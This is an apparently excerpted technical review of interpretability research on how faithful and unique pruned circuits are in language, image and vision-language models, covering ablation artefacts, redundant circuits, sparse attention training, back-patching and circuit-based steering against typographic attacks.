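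The last test ran the circuits on a new kind of prompt. For example, after "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search used only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get them right by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

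The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on the original prompts. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, but for many of the circuits it was close to zero. They had evidently used the second name. (How much circuits vary between runs is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

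These circuits may not have been entirely new mechanisms. The full model did slightly better on opposite-gender prompts, at 0.89, so it may also use the second name a little. If so, the search produced a circuit that depends entirely on a minor part of the model's computation, and the circuit would still be a poor explanation of the model.

The replication replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of the mean values that Gao and colleagues had used, because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that mean values might have given more faithful circuits, although these needed around 100 nodes for matching pronouns. The results are therefore a stronger criticism of optimising for small size and low error than of training sparse models.

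### Help from layer normalisation

Small circuits can do so well partly because of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each module and again before the final prediction. It divides the vector by a measure of its size, so a contribution's effect on the prediction depends on how large it is relative to everything else in the stream.

Suppose ten nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, and the final vector has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal for the right answer is 2/10 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes and the final vector shrinks to a size of 0.5, the signal is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, twice as strong as in the full model.

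The replication found that the final vectors were smaller in pruned models. To remove the boost, the researcher recorded each normalisation step's divisor in the full model and used the same divisors in the circuit. In the example above, this would lower the single node's signal to 0.2/10 = 0.02, so the circuit would need all ten nodes to match the model. With the divisors frozen, the real circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error.

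Freezing the normalisation made the larger model's circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts but made the smaller model's generalise worse. The researcher found this surprising and suggested that the settings chosen for each search might have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other. Freezing removes one way of compensating for missing parts, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

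The softmax similarly compensates when researchers cut attention edges, because the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one. Vision-language models also normalise the residual stream, so both effects could help a pruned video model.

### Removing different parts each time

Most tests remove everything outside the circuit at once, so the search can overfit to that single, predictable condition. A stricter method removes a random part of the rest of the model each time and requires the circuit to work in every case.

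This would expose the one-head circuit in the invented model. Head D gives the right answer when everything else is removed, but when E is restored, the two cancel and the score is 0, so the circuit works only while E is missing.

The stricter test would also reject a circuit made up of A, B and C, because restoring E without D cancels the contribution of those three heads. D and E are both active in the full model, so a complete description of the model would have to include them. But a researcher who only wants to know where the answer comes from might reasonably accept the three-head circuit.

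An even harder test uses an optimiser to find the removals that do the most damage. Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a model's weights into simple parts, first used random removals and then switched to adversarial ones because they are a harder test. The optimiser needs restrictions, or it can make even a faithful circuit fail by combining many small, accidental effects on each input. One solution is to require a single set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

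Varying the removals should also make freezing the normalisation unnecessary, because the size of the residual stream changes from test to test and the circuit can't rely on a particular boost.

### Training the attention edges to be sparse

Another approach changes the model itself so that it needs few attention edges. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave existing text models further training with a gate on every attention edge. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key, so different inputs can open different edges. The output of a head becomes

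[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

where *A* contains a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates act after the softmax, so closing an edge doesn't increase the weight on the others. Training minimised the expected number of open edges while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level.

After this training, GPT-2 used on average 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%. OLMo largely kept its performance on the benchmarks tested. Circuits that accounted for 90% of the models' preference for the right answer needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models. GPT-2's circuit for copying a sequence of letters shrank from 61 heads to 9.

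These reductions are much larger than the 58% of edges cut in the video experiment, but they come from models whose weights were changed. The new training encouraged each model to move its computation onto fewer edges. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the original computation is redundant. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean the original OLMo used only the 0.44% of edges that the new version uses.

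In a small demonstration, Draye and colleagues trained two models to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on attention edges and one without. Both learned to add, but the first used the digits it needed and, where necessary, the carry, while the second spread information over nearly all the positions. We therefore couldn't learn how the dense model adds by studying the sparse one. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

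Training for sparsity is still useful if people are willing to use the sparse model itself, because its circuits then describe the system that produces the answers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an interpretable role, a far larger share than in dense models. This suggests that the benefit of sparse training doesn't depend entirely on the pruning method criticised in the replication.

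The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two, so that a change in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the dense one. In two early tests, changing a single channel in the sparse model shifted the dense model's answer in the expected direction, though the shift was weaker in one test.

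### How much freedom the video mask had

Kim and colleagues pruned their video models using knockouts rather than learned gates. They tested three kinds of connection in blocks of five layers and kept each kind in the blocks where removing it did enough harm. A model with 32 layers has seven such blocks, the last one incomplete, so the mask depends on at most 3 × 7 = 21 yes-or-no choices. The table compares this with two of the learned selections. The last column gives the number of yes-or-no choices, or bits, needed to pick out one selection among all those of the same size or type.

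| Selection | What it chooses | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Video mask, 7B model | 3 kinds of connection in 7 blocks of layers | 21 |
| CodeLlama circuit | 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges | about 13,800 |
| Mask on random Wide ResNet-50 | 30% of 69 million weights | about 61 million |

The video mask involves so few choices that there is little room for a delicate combination that keeps D and removes E. Kim and colleagues also based those choices on what happened when they damaged the intact model, not on which mask gave the pruned model the best score. The mask then worked on tasks and benchmarks they had not used to choose it, whereas many circuits in the replication failed on a new kind of prompt. The selection itself therefore probably did not create the pruned video model's ability to answer.

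The mask gives a much coarser description than a component circuit, because it keeps or cuts whole kinds of connection at a time. A component circuit can identify the individual heads involved, but the search that finds it has more ways to give those heads a new role.

Premise 3 can still be false when the mask is coarse. The pruned video model may compensate for the missing edges even though nobody searched for a mask that would make it do so. Researchers could test for this with the checks from the replication, comparing what information the last position receives from the question's words in the intact and pruned models, and which heads carry it. If these differed substantially, the pruned model would be producing its answers in a different way, even if its scores were similar.

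## Several subgraphs for one behaviour

Kim and colleagues compared their video mask with random cuts, but not with other masks that might plausibly have worked, so they didn't test premise 4, that no other subgraph would have passed. In the earlier toy model where either of two routes was enough, two different selections passed the same test. This can easily happen in trained models, which also have a good deal of redundancy.

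### Layers that make up for one another

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found one kind of redundancy in how a 7-billion-parameter language model recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because later layers that rely on the original output should also add less to the score.

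When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. As an invented example, suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score. If, after its removal, a later attention layer adds 0.9 more and the MLPs subtract 0.6 less, the score falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the removed layer's contribution.

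McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The compensation was only partial, and it appeared in a model trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

A newer paper, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), disputes part of this account. It reports that heads already oppose each other in the undamaged model, and that all the heads it could test in the indirect-object task counteracted other heads. If so, some apparent backups may be opposing heads whose effect weakens when there is less to oppose. On either account, the harm from removing a part can greatly understate what the part normally contributes. A search that selects parts by that harm may discard the original and keep its substitute.

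### Choosing between interchangeable edges

A search for a small circuit has to drop one of two edges even when they are equally good. The automatic method ACDC goes through the edges between components one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision.

Suppose edges P and Q carry the same information, and the search removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than 0.001. On one set of examples, removing P changes the output by 0.0009, so the search removes it. Removing Q as well would then change the output by 2, so Q stays. On another set of examples, removing P changes the output by 0.0011, so P stays and the search removes Q instead. The two circuits contain different edges because the effect of removing P differed by 0.0002, although the model is the same.

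### Counting every explanation of a toy network

Researchers can list every subgraph of a very small network, which is not possible for a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It then ran every possible subgraph as a separate network, and 85 of them got every answer right.

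The neurons in each of the 85 circuits could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways that fitted their actual values, which makes about 45,500 readings in total. Some of the circuits presumably differ only by a harmless extra connection, so the 85 are not all unrelated routes. But the readings can differ in their intermediate steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate results.

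They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched. They tested each match with interchange interventions, a stricter test that swaps internal values and checks whether the algorithm predicts the network's new answer. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on this test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

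When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and the researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but they say someone would have to show why the problem goes away. They also ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation can be useful for prediction and control even if there are others. It often matters to an engineer repairing a fault, because two explanations that place the fault in different locations lead to different repairs.

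### Asking a search for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

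As the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and they could still find other circuits that worked well after excluding any one of the three.

This is strong evidence that many subgraphs of GPT-2 can do the task in isolation. Chen and colleagues also claim that these subgraphs coexist in the model's normal operation, unlike backups that act only after damage. Their evidence for this is weaker because they set every removed edge to zero, so their search may have assembled mechanisms that the full model doesn't use.

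One of their own results supports the same conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept every other edge, the model chose the right name 46.2% of the time, which is about chance. The edges they kept included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289, so if that circuit were a complete alternative running alongside the first, the model should still have worked. Perhaps the 96 edges the circuits share are vital to both, in which case the circuits are less independent than their overlap suggests. Or perhaps the second circuit works only when the edges around it are removed, and is partly a product of pruning.

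### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The penalty on overlap forced those circuits to differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much circuits differ without such a penalty. They used a pure copying task and five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more random words. It then reads the first five again and has to produce the target.

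The task stays the same whichever words are used, so the researchers could vary the words alone. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of the five conditions, they drew three new sets of words and sequences and ran ACDC on each set. Across five models, this produced 75 circuits.

All the circuits did well on the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. In every model but the smallest, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Each also beat 100 random selections of the same size. Removing any one of them from the full model left an accuracy of at most 0.44%.

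The circuits still differed a good deal. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The last two columns cover the edges found in all five conditions and those found in only one.

| Pythia model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy retained by edges found in all five conditions | Transfer of edges found in one condition |
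|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

An overlap of 0.385 means two circuits of equal size have about 56% of their edges in common. Random selections with 2.8% of the edges would overlap by about 0.014, so the search is finding something stable. But circuits for the same band differ nearly as much as circuits for different bands. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three draws. Circuits from different draws nevertheless performed about equally well on each other's test data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

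The circuits differed slightly but reliably between bands, and in the larger models those for rare words were consistently bigger. To test whether this reflected a different mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found only for one band. If those edges were specialised for that band, they should have helped the other bands much less. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 0.010. A comparison of structure alone might have suggested that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism, which these results do not support.

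The researchers call this "phantom specialization". They found that the edges present in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictly shared edges and the full circuit, in every model above 70M. The strictly shared edges did poorly on their own in large models, probably because some edges are interchangeable. If three edges can each do the same job and each circuit contains a different one, the strictly shared set includes none of them and can't do that job.

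Transfer was uneven. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the direction reversed in four of the five models when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement. Their explanation seems reasonable, but a circuit that loses 20 points on rarer words isn't fully interchangeable with one that doesn't.

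They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band. The swap worked best at a late layer, such as layer 21 of 24, so the result shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about whether they found the answer by the same route.

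### A control with two real mechanisms

Finding no difference in function means little if the method cannot detect one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall of the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. So before running any circuit search, the researchers had established that each of these six models had two distinct mechanisms.

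The search distinguished the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer was about −6%). The method can therefore detect a difference this clear, but two mechanisms that compete within a large pretrained model might be much harder to separate.

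Trained models can have different mechanisms for one behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped examples before searching and found some task variants whose circuits didn't work on each other's examples. In another case, a circuit for problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but the two-operand circuit didn't work on problems with three. Searching on all the examples together can merge such mechanisms into one circuit that describes none of them.

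### Scoring selected edges or whole components

The usual way of scoring circuits, source-level scoring, hides much of this variation. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, whereas edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the search selected. If a head has 300 outgoing edges and the circuit includes two of them, source-level scoring restores the other 298.

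Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges found in all five conditions both ways. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. The higher number measures the larger subgraph that was actually run, not the reported circuit. Two circuits that use the same heads in different ways also get nearly the same source-level score, so their differences seem unimportant or go unnoticed.

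The video mask's score has a similar limitation, because many different routes from particular patches to particular words would fit inside the same mask.

### A search that found the same heads five times

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report much more stable results in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. Their method learns masks over whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons. They replace the value of each removed component with its value on a corrupted prompt, because they think that using zeros or means can lead a search to learn a new solution instead of finding the model's own.

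They ran it five times on the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2-1B, initialising the masks randomly each time. The resulting circuit keeps 58 of the model's 512 attention heads. They describe the selected heads and the share of each layer removed as "highly consistent" across runs, and conclude that the method recovers the same circuits each time.

This doesn't contradict the Pythia results, because the two studies changed different things between runs. Haider and colleagues changed only the starting point of the search, while Bayat Makou and colleagues drew new words and sequences each time, which is a harder test of stability. The search methods, tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

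They also counted different units. Suppose one circuit sends information from the input to head A, from A to head B, and from B to the output. Another sends it from the input to A and B separately, and from each of them to the output. The circuits share both heads but only two of five distinct edges, so their overlap is 100% in heads and 40% in edges. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't show which of the retained parts exchange information. Two circuits can also have similar numbers of neurons per layer without having the same neurons.

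Finding the same circuit repeatedly also can't establish that it is unique, because the search method may favour that circuit and miss others. Learned masks may also differ across starting points, as they did for the 77 pronoun circuits, many of which relied on the wrong name. It would help to rerun the Llama search on fresh prompts and report overlap for neurons and edges as well as heads.

### Claims that survive

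If a circuit keeps task accuracy, a researcher can conclude only that it is one of the subgraphs that can do the task under the kind of ablation used. This is enough for some purposes, such as showing that the task needs no more than a certain number of parts.

Repeated searches allow a stronger claim about the edges that keep appearing. In Pythia, the edges common to all conditions involved a disproportionate number of the heads known to carry out copying, some of which attend to the previous word while others find an earlier match and copy what came next. Because independent work had identified these heads, the overlap makes it much more likely that the shared edges reflect the model's own mechanism. Recurrence alone is weaker evidence, because the same search may have the same bias every time.

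A researcher can call a route indispensable only after showing that it is necessary by itself. Removing a whole circuit does not show this for its individual edges. Each Pythia circuit was necessary as a set, yet many of its edges were missing from other circuits that worked equally well. A more demanding test would forbid the route and search for any circuit that works without it, as Chen and colleagues did with their three edges.

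### Repeating the search and swapping circuits

The recommendations from the Pythia study amount to a practical test that other researchers could apply:

1. Run the search at least three times on fresh examples, and preferably five times for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. Report how far the circuits overlap, next to the overlap expected from random selections of the same size.
3. Run each circuit on the inputs used to find the others, keeping only the selected edges.
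4. Keep the edges that most runs selected, and test them alone.

Low overlap with good transfer suggests that the circuits have interchangeable parts. If transfer is also poor, the conditions may use different mechanisms, provided each circuit works on its own inputs. Extracting many circuits takes considerable compute. The 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU hours, on models far smaller than most vision-language models.

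### What would carry over to images

All of these results come from text models or toy networks, and nearly all concern component circuits. The problem of interchangeable parts should also apply to attention edges from image tokens. It may well be worse there, because the token-dropping experiments suggest that many image tokens carry the same information.

Suppose 30 patches show parts of a red bus, and the word "colour" needs to read only one of them. Any one of the 30 edges would then be enough on its own, and more than a billion selections of edges would work in total. A search would return one of these selections, and a heat map of it would give a false impression of precision. Treating all the patches on the bus as one unit would remove most of this variation, and the test could then support the claim that the word reads from the bus.

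ACDC would also hide the variation, because it keeps or removes each edge between components for all token positions at once. Two circuits could therefore look identical while reading from different patches. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this as a limitation even for short text prompts that all have the same layout.

The video mask has far fewer alternatives, because Kim and colleagues chose among whole blocks of layers. They could still apply the same test by deriving a mask from each of TVBench's ten tasks, not just from Action Antonym, and running every mask on every task. Overlap should then be reported as shared layers for each kind of connection, because most edges connect frames to each other and a count of individual edges would mostly measure agreement about those.

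## Tests beyond accuracy in vision-language models

Most of the stricter tests described so far come from text models, but since 2025 researchers have applied several of them to models that process images. None of these studies repeats the video experiment, but each tests at least one of the four premises more directly than a benchmark score can. One study cuts attention edges, as Kim and colleagues did, while the others work with heads, neurons or edges between components.

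### Making a counterfactual image

Good counterfactual inputs are harder to make for images than for sentences. In the indirect-object task, a researcher can replace one name with another of the same length, so every other word stays in the same position and the result is still an ordinary sentence.

An object in a photograph covers many patches, and its shadow and reflections also carry information about it. To turn a red bus blue, a researcher has to recolour the bus in every patch it covers, including those it shares with the road, and also recolour its reflection in a shop window. The change then spreads to other patches, because the vision encoder mixes information between them. Blacking out the bus is simpler, but it leaves a silhouette and produces a picture unlike those in the training data.

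Four studies deal with this in different ways:

- Nikankin and colleagues take a different picture from the same task, with a different answer. It is a natural input, but nearly everything in it differs from the original.
- Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use pictures with the object cut out and the gap filled by an inpainting model, which paints in plausible background.
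- Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, keep the picture and change the question.
- Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, add irrelevant pictures next to the relevant one. As a check, they replace the irrelevant pictures with black ones of the same size, which keeps the number of image tokens constant.

The choice of comparison picture affects which edges a circuit can contain. Suppose a classifier's score for "zebra" gets 3 points from the stripes and 1 from the grassland behind the animal. Inpainting removes the stripes but not the grassland, so an edge that carries only information about the grassland has almost the same value for both pictures. Swapping one value for the other changes almost nothing, and a search will drop the edge even though the model uses it. Żukowska and colleagues want this effect because they are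 looking for the route that recognises the object, but their circuit couldn't explain why a model reports a zebra in a picture of an empty savannah.

### The same task in text and in pictures

Vision-language models often do better on a task presented as text than on the same task presented as an image. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, counted correctly in 79.3% of written lists of objects and 70.9% of pictures. To find out why, Nikankin and colleagues built text and image versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

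Their units were attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position. They estimated every unit's importance from gradients, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the values of the rest with those from the counterfactual prompt. They searched for circuits on three quarters of the prompts and evaluated them on the rest. The smallest circuits with a normalised score F above 0.8 contained 1% to 20% of a model's units for text and 3% to 20% for images. Because F uses the logit difference, a circuit that gave the right answers but with a much weaker preference for them would have failed. F is therefore a stricter test than accuracy for premise 2, that the reduced model behaves as the full one does.

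The researchers then divided each circuit by position into the part that processes the data (the image or its written equivalent), the part at the question's words, and the part at the last position. They scored the overlap between the text and image circuits on a scale where 0% is the overlap of two random circuits of the same sizes and 100% is a perfect match. The score was close to zero for the data and averaged 12% at the question's words and 38% at the last position.

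The researchers next swapped parts between the image and text circuits. Each circuit still worked with the other's units at the question's words, and swapping the units at the last position also did little harm. Swapping the data parts was no better than inserting random units, even though the researchers switched on each swapped unit at every data position.

Two sets of units with little in common can therefore do the same job at the question's words. This is good evidence against premise 4, that no other subgraph would have passed. The swaps took place inside pruned models, so they don't establish that the intact model uses both sets on the same picture.

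The low overlap is weaker evidence than it appears that models process questions about text and images with different units. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the same copying task shared only about half of their edges when the search used new words. Random circuits are too easy a baseline. A better one would be the overlap between two circuits found for the same image task on different pictures.

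### Moving late image representations to earlier layers

The failed data swaps suggested that the gap between text and images arises while the model processes the image. Nikankin and colleagues found that the vectors at image positions become more like those of the equivalent text, but mostly in later layers. By then, information from the image has already passed to the positions of the question's words. If that delay causes errors, supplying the later vectors to earlier layers should improve the answers.

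They tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the model on a picture and record the vectors at all image positions in a late layer, or in a window of three or five layers.
2. Run it again on the same picture, and insert those vectors at the image positions in an earlier layer.
3. Let the rest of the model run normally.

The best version for counting in Gemma 3 moved the vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Across models and tasks, accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging moods, while Qwen2-VL gained 0.3 on recalling facts. The three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

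Back-patching also gives the image extra processing, which might help by itself. The researchers therefore also back-patched the text prompts, whose vectors needed no such alignment, and the gains were smaller than those for images in about 79% of cases. The main reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each task. The mood-judging task had only 245 pictures.

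This kind of test is valuable because it uses an explanation to predict a change in the full model, so the improvement could not have come from choosing a convenient subgraph. But back-patching replaces whole vectors, so while it supports the account of where the delay occurs, it gives little evidence about whether the circuits contain the right heads and neurons.

### Component edges in image encoders

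Żukowska and colleagues used their method, Vi-CD, to look for component edges in two image models, neither of which contains a language model. ViT-B assigns photographs to ImageNet classes, and OpenCLIP matches pictures with written labels. Vision-language models use networks like these as vision encoders.

Vi-CD adapts ACDC's edge-by-edge search. It takes replacement values from the inpainted picture and evaluates each edge by its effect on the score for the right class. All heads in a layer share one input, which keeps the number of edges manageable. The researchers ran a separate search for each class, using 128 pictures that the model had classified correctly.

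In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified pictures of their class almost perfectly. They were about ten times sparser than circuits of similar accuracy from EAP-IG, the strongest of the other methods tested.

A zebra circuit only has to recognise zebras, so one that answered "zebra" for every picture would score 100%. The researchers partly address this weakness by merging the circuits for two classes and testing whether the merged circuit can tell the classes apart. They report that it can, without further training, which would not be possible if each original circuit always gave the same answer.

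They also tested premise 4 by running the search 20 times per class, each time on a different set of 128 pictures. Pairs of circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, and about a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Searches on more pictures produced more similar circuits, and edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that several partly overlapping subgraphs can perform the same function, and suggest treating the result of a search as one sample from a range of plausible circuits.

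### Steering as validation

Steering means changing a model's internal values as it runs to push its output in a chosen direction. It can test premise 3, that the pruned model computes its answers the same way the full model does. Steering leaves the rest of the model active, so predictions of its effects would probably be wrong if they were based on a mechanism that exists only after pruning.

The main test used typographic attacks, in which someone adds a word to a picture to mislead the model. With "orange" written across a photograph, OpenCLIP often classifies the photograph as an orange. Żukowska and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this error by using the picture with the word as the original and the picture without it as the counterfactual. For every component that sends information along one of the circuit's edges, they calculated *v*, the average difference that the added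 word makes to its output. During classification, they changed the component's output *h* to

h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / (v · v)

Here α sets the steering strength. If *h* is (3, 2) and *v* is (1, 0), then *c* is 3, and full steering (α = 1) leaves (0, 2), which removes the part that signals the added word and keeps the rest intact. If *h* points away from *v*, the formula changes nothing.

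The table shows averages over 13 words that worked well as attacks. Attack success is the share of pictures that the model labels with the written word.

| Added text | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
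| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers report results at the steering strength that reduces attack success by 90%, so the side effects are more informative than the fall itself. Clean accuracy fell by little more than one point in the first two cases but by seven in the third. Steering along the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less, and steering along edges outside the circuit sometimes increased it.

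Random edges did better in another test, where OpenCLIP had to find the right caption for a photograph after researchers had inserted words such as weapon names into some of the captions. Without steering, the model retrieved an altered caption 11.7% of the time. Steering with circuits for recognising rifles and revolvers reduced this to around 5%. Random edges reduced it to about 9%, some 40% of the same effect, so the choice of edges doesn't explain the whole reduction.

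The steering changes a component's output, so it probably also affects components that receive that output through edges outside the circuit. Source-level scoring of text circuits has the same problem. The results therefore support the choice of components better than the choice of edges.

### A picture that contradicts what the model knows

Lietzow and colleagues studied what happens when a model's knowledge conflicts with a picture. They used 469 recoloured pictures of everyday things, such as a blue strawberry, and asked about both the colour in the picture ("What color is this strawberry here?") and the usual colour ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). Five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters answered 86% to 96% of the questions correctly when there was no conflict. When the picture showed the wrong colour and the models were asked for the usual one, they answered only 18% to 56%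 correctly, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture.

The units were attention heads, MLPs and whole layers, all at the last position. The researchers ran a model with both questions about the same picture, copied one unit's output from one run into the other, and calculated

R = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the pictured one. The source run supplies the output, and the target run receives it. Suppose the difference is 2 for the "usually" question and −4 for the "here" question. If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run changes the difference to −1, then R is (−1 − 2)/(−4 − 2), or 0.5. The answer also flips from red to blue, because the difference is now negative.

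Lietzow and colleagues report that only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads strongly influence the conflict. That percentage depends heavily on their threshold. They selected heads more than two standard deviations from the mean along the main direction of variation in the scores, and about 4.6% of any normal distribution lies that far out.

Ablation gives better evidence that a few heads control the outcome. A head is "promoting" if copying its output pushes the answer towards the source run's. The researchers set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero at the last position, and the table shows how often the answer then flipped.

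| Model | Knowledge answers flipped | Picture answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The models depend on these heads to answer from knowledge, but largely not to answer from the picture. The researchers conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and need a small group of heads to answer from knowledge instead. Zeroing the heads that opposed the copied answer flipped at most 19.2% of the knowledge answers, so removing just any few influential heads is not enough to flip most of them, although these groups contained fewer heads.

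The contrast may partly arise because the knowledge answers were easier to flip to begin with. These models often fail to give the usual colour, so even their correct knowledge answers may have had only a small lead, which any disturbance could reverse. Comparing answers with similar leads, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues did for text circuits, would help separate the two explanations. The contrast was also weaker when the researchers selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question. Ablating those heads flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of the picture answers, depending on the model.

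Lietzow and colleagues also describe the heads as sufficient to restore an answer from knowledge, but their results don't support this for single heads. Copying a promoting head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run switched between 26.9% and 74.0% of answers to the pictured colour. Copying in the opposite direction, which should restore the usual colour if one head were sufficient, switched at most 2.6%.

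The heads seem to have two roles. Earlier routing heads affect what information reaches the answer, and writing heads in late layers add the answer itself to the residual stream. To tell them apart, the researchers converted the change in each head's output into scores for words. The pictured colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples for a small group of late heads, but almost never for most of the other heads.

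In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of the heads' attention that went to the image fell by about 0.2 when the question asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, that share hardly changed, yet ablating the heads had just as large an effect. Neither attention maps nor a list of attention edges would therefore have shown what these heads do in PaliGemma.

To test whether the result was specific to colour, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand. They found 83% to 100% of the original promoting heads again. Ablation flipped 38% to 59% of the knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of the picture answers. These percentages are rough because there were only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

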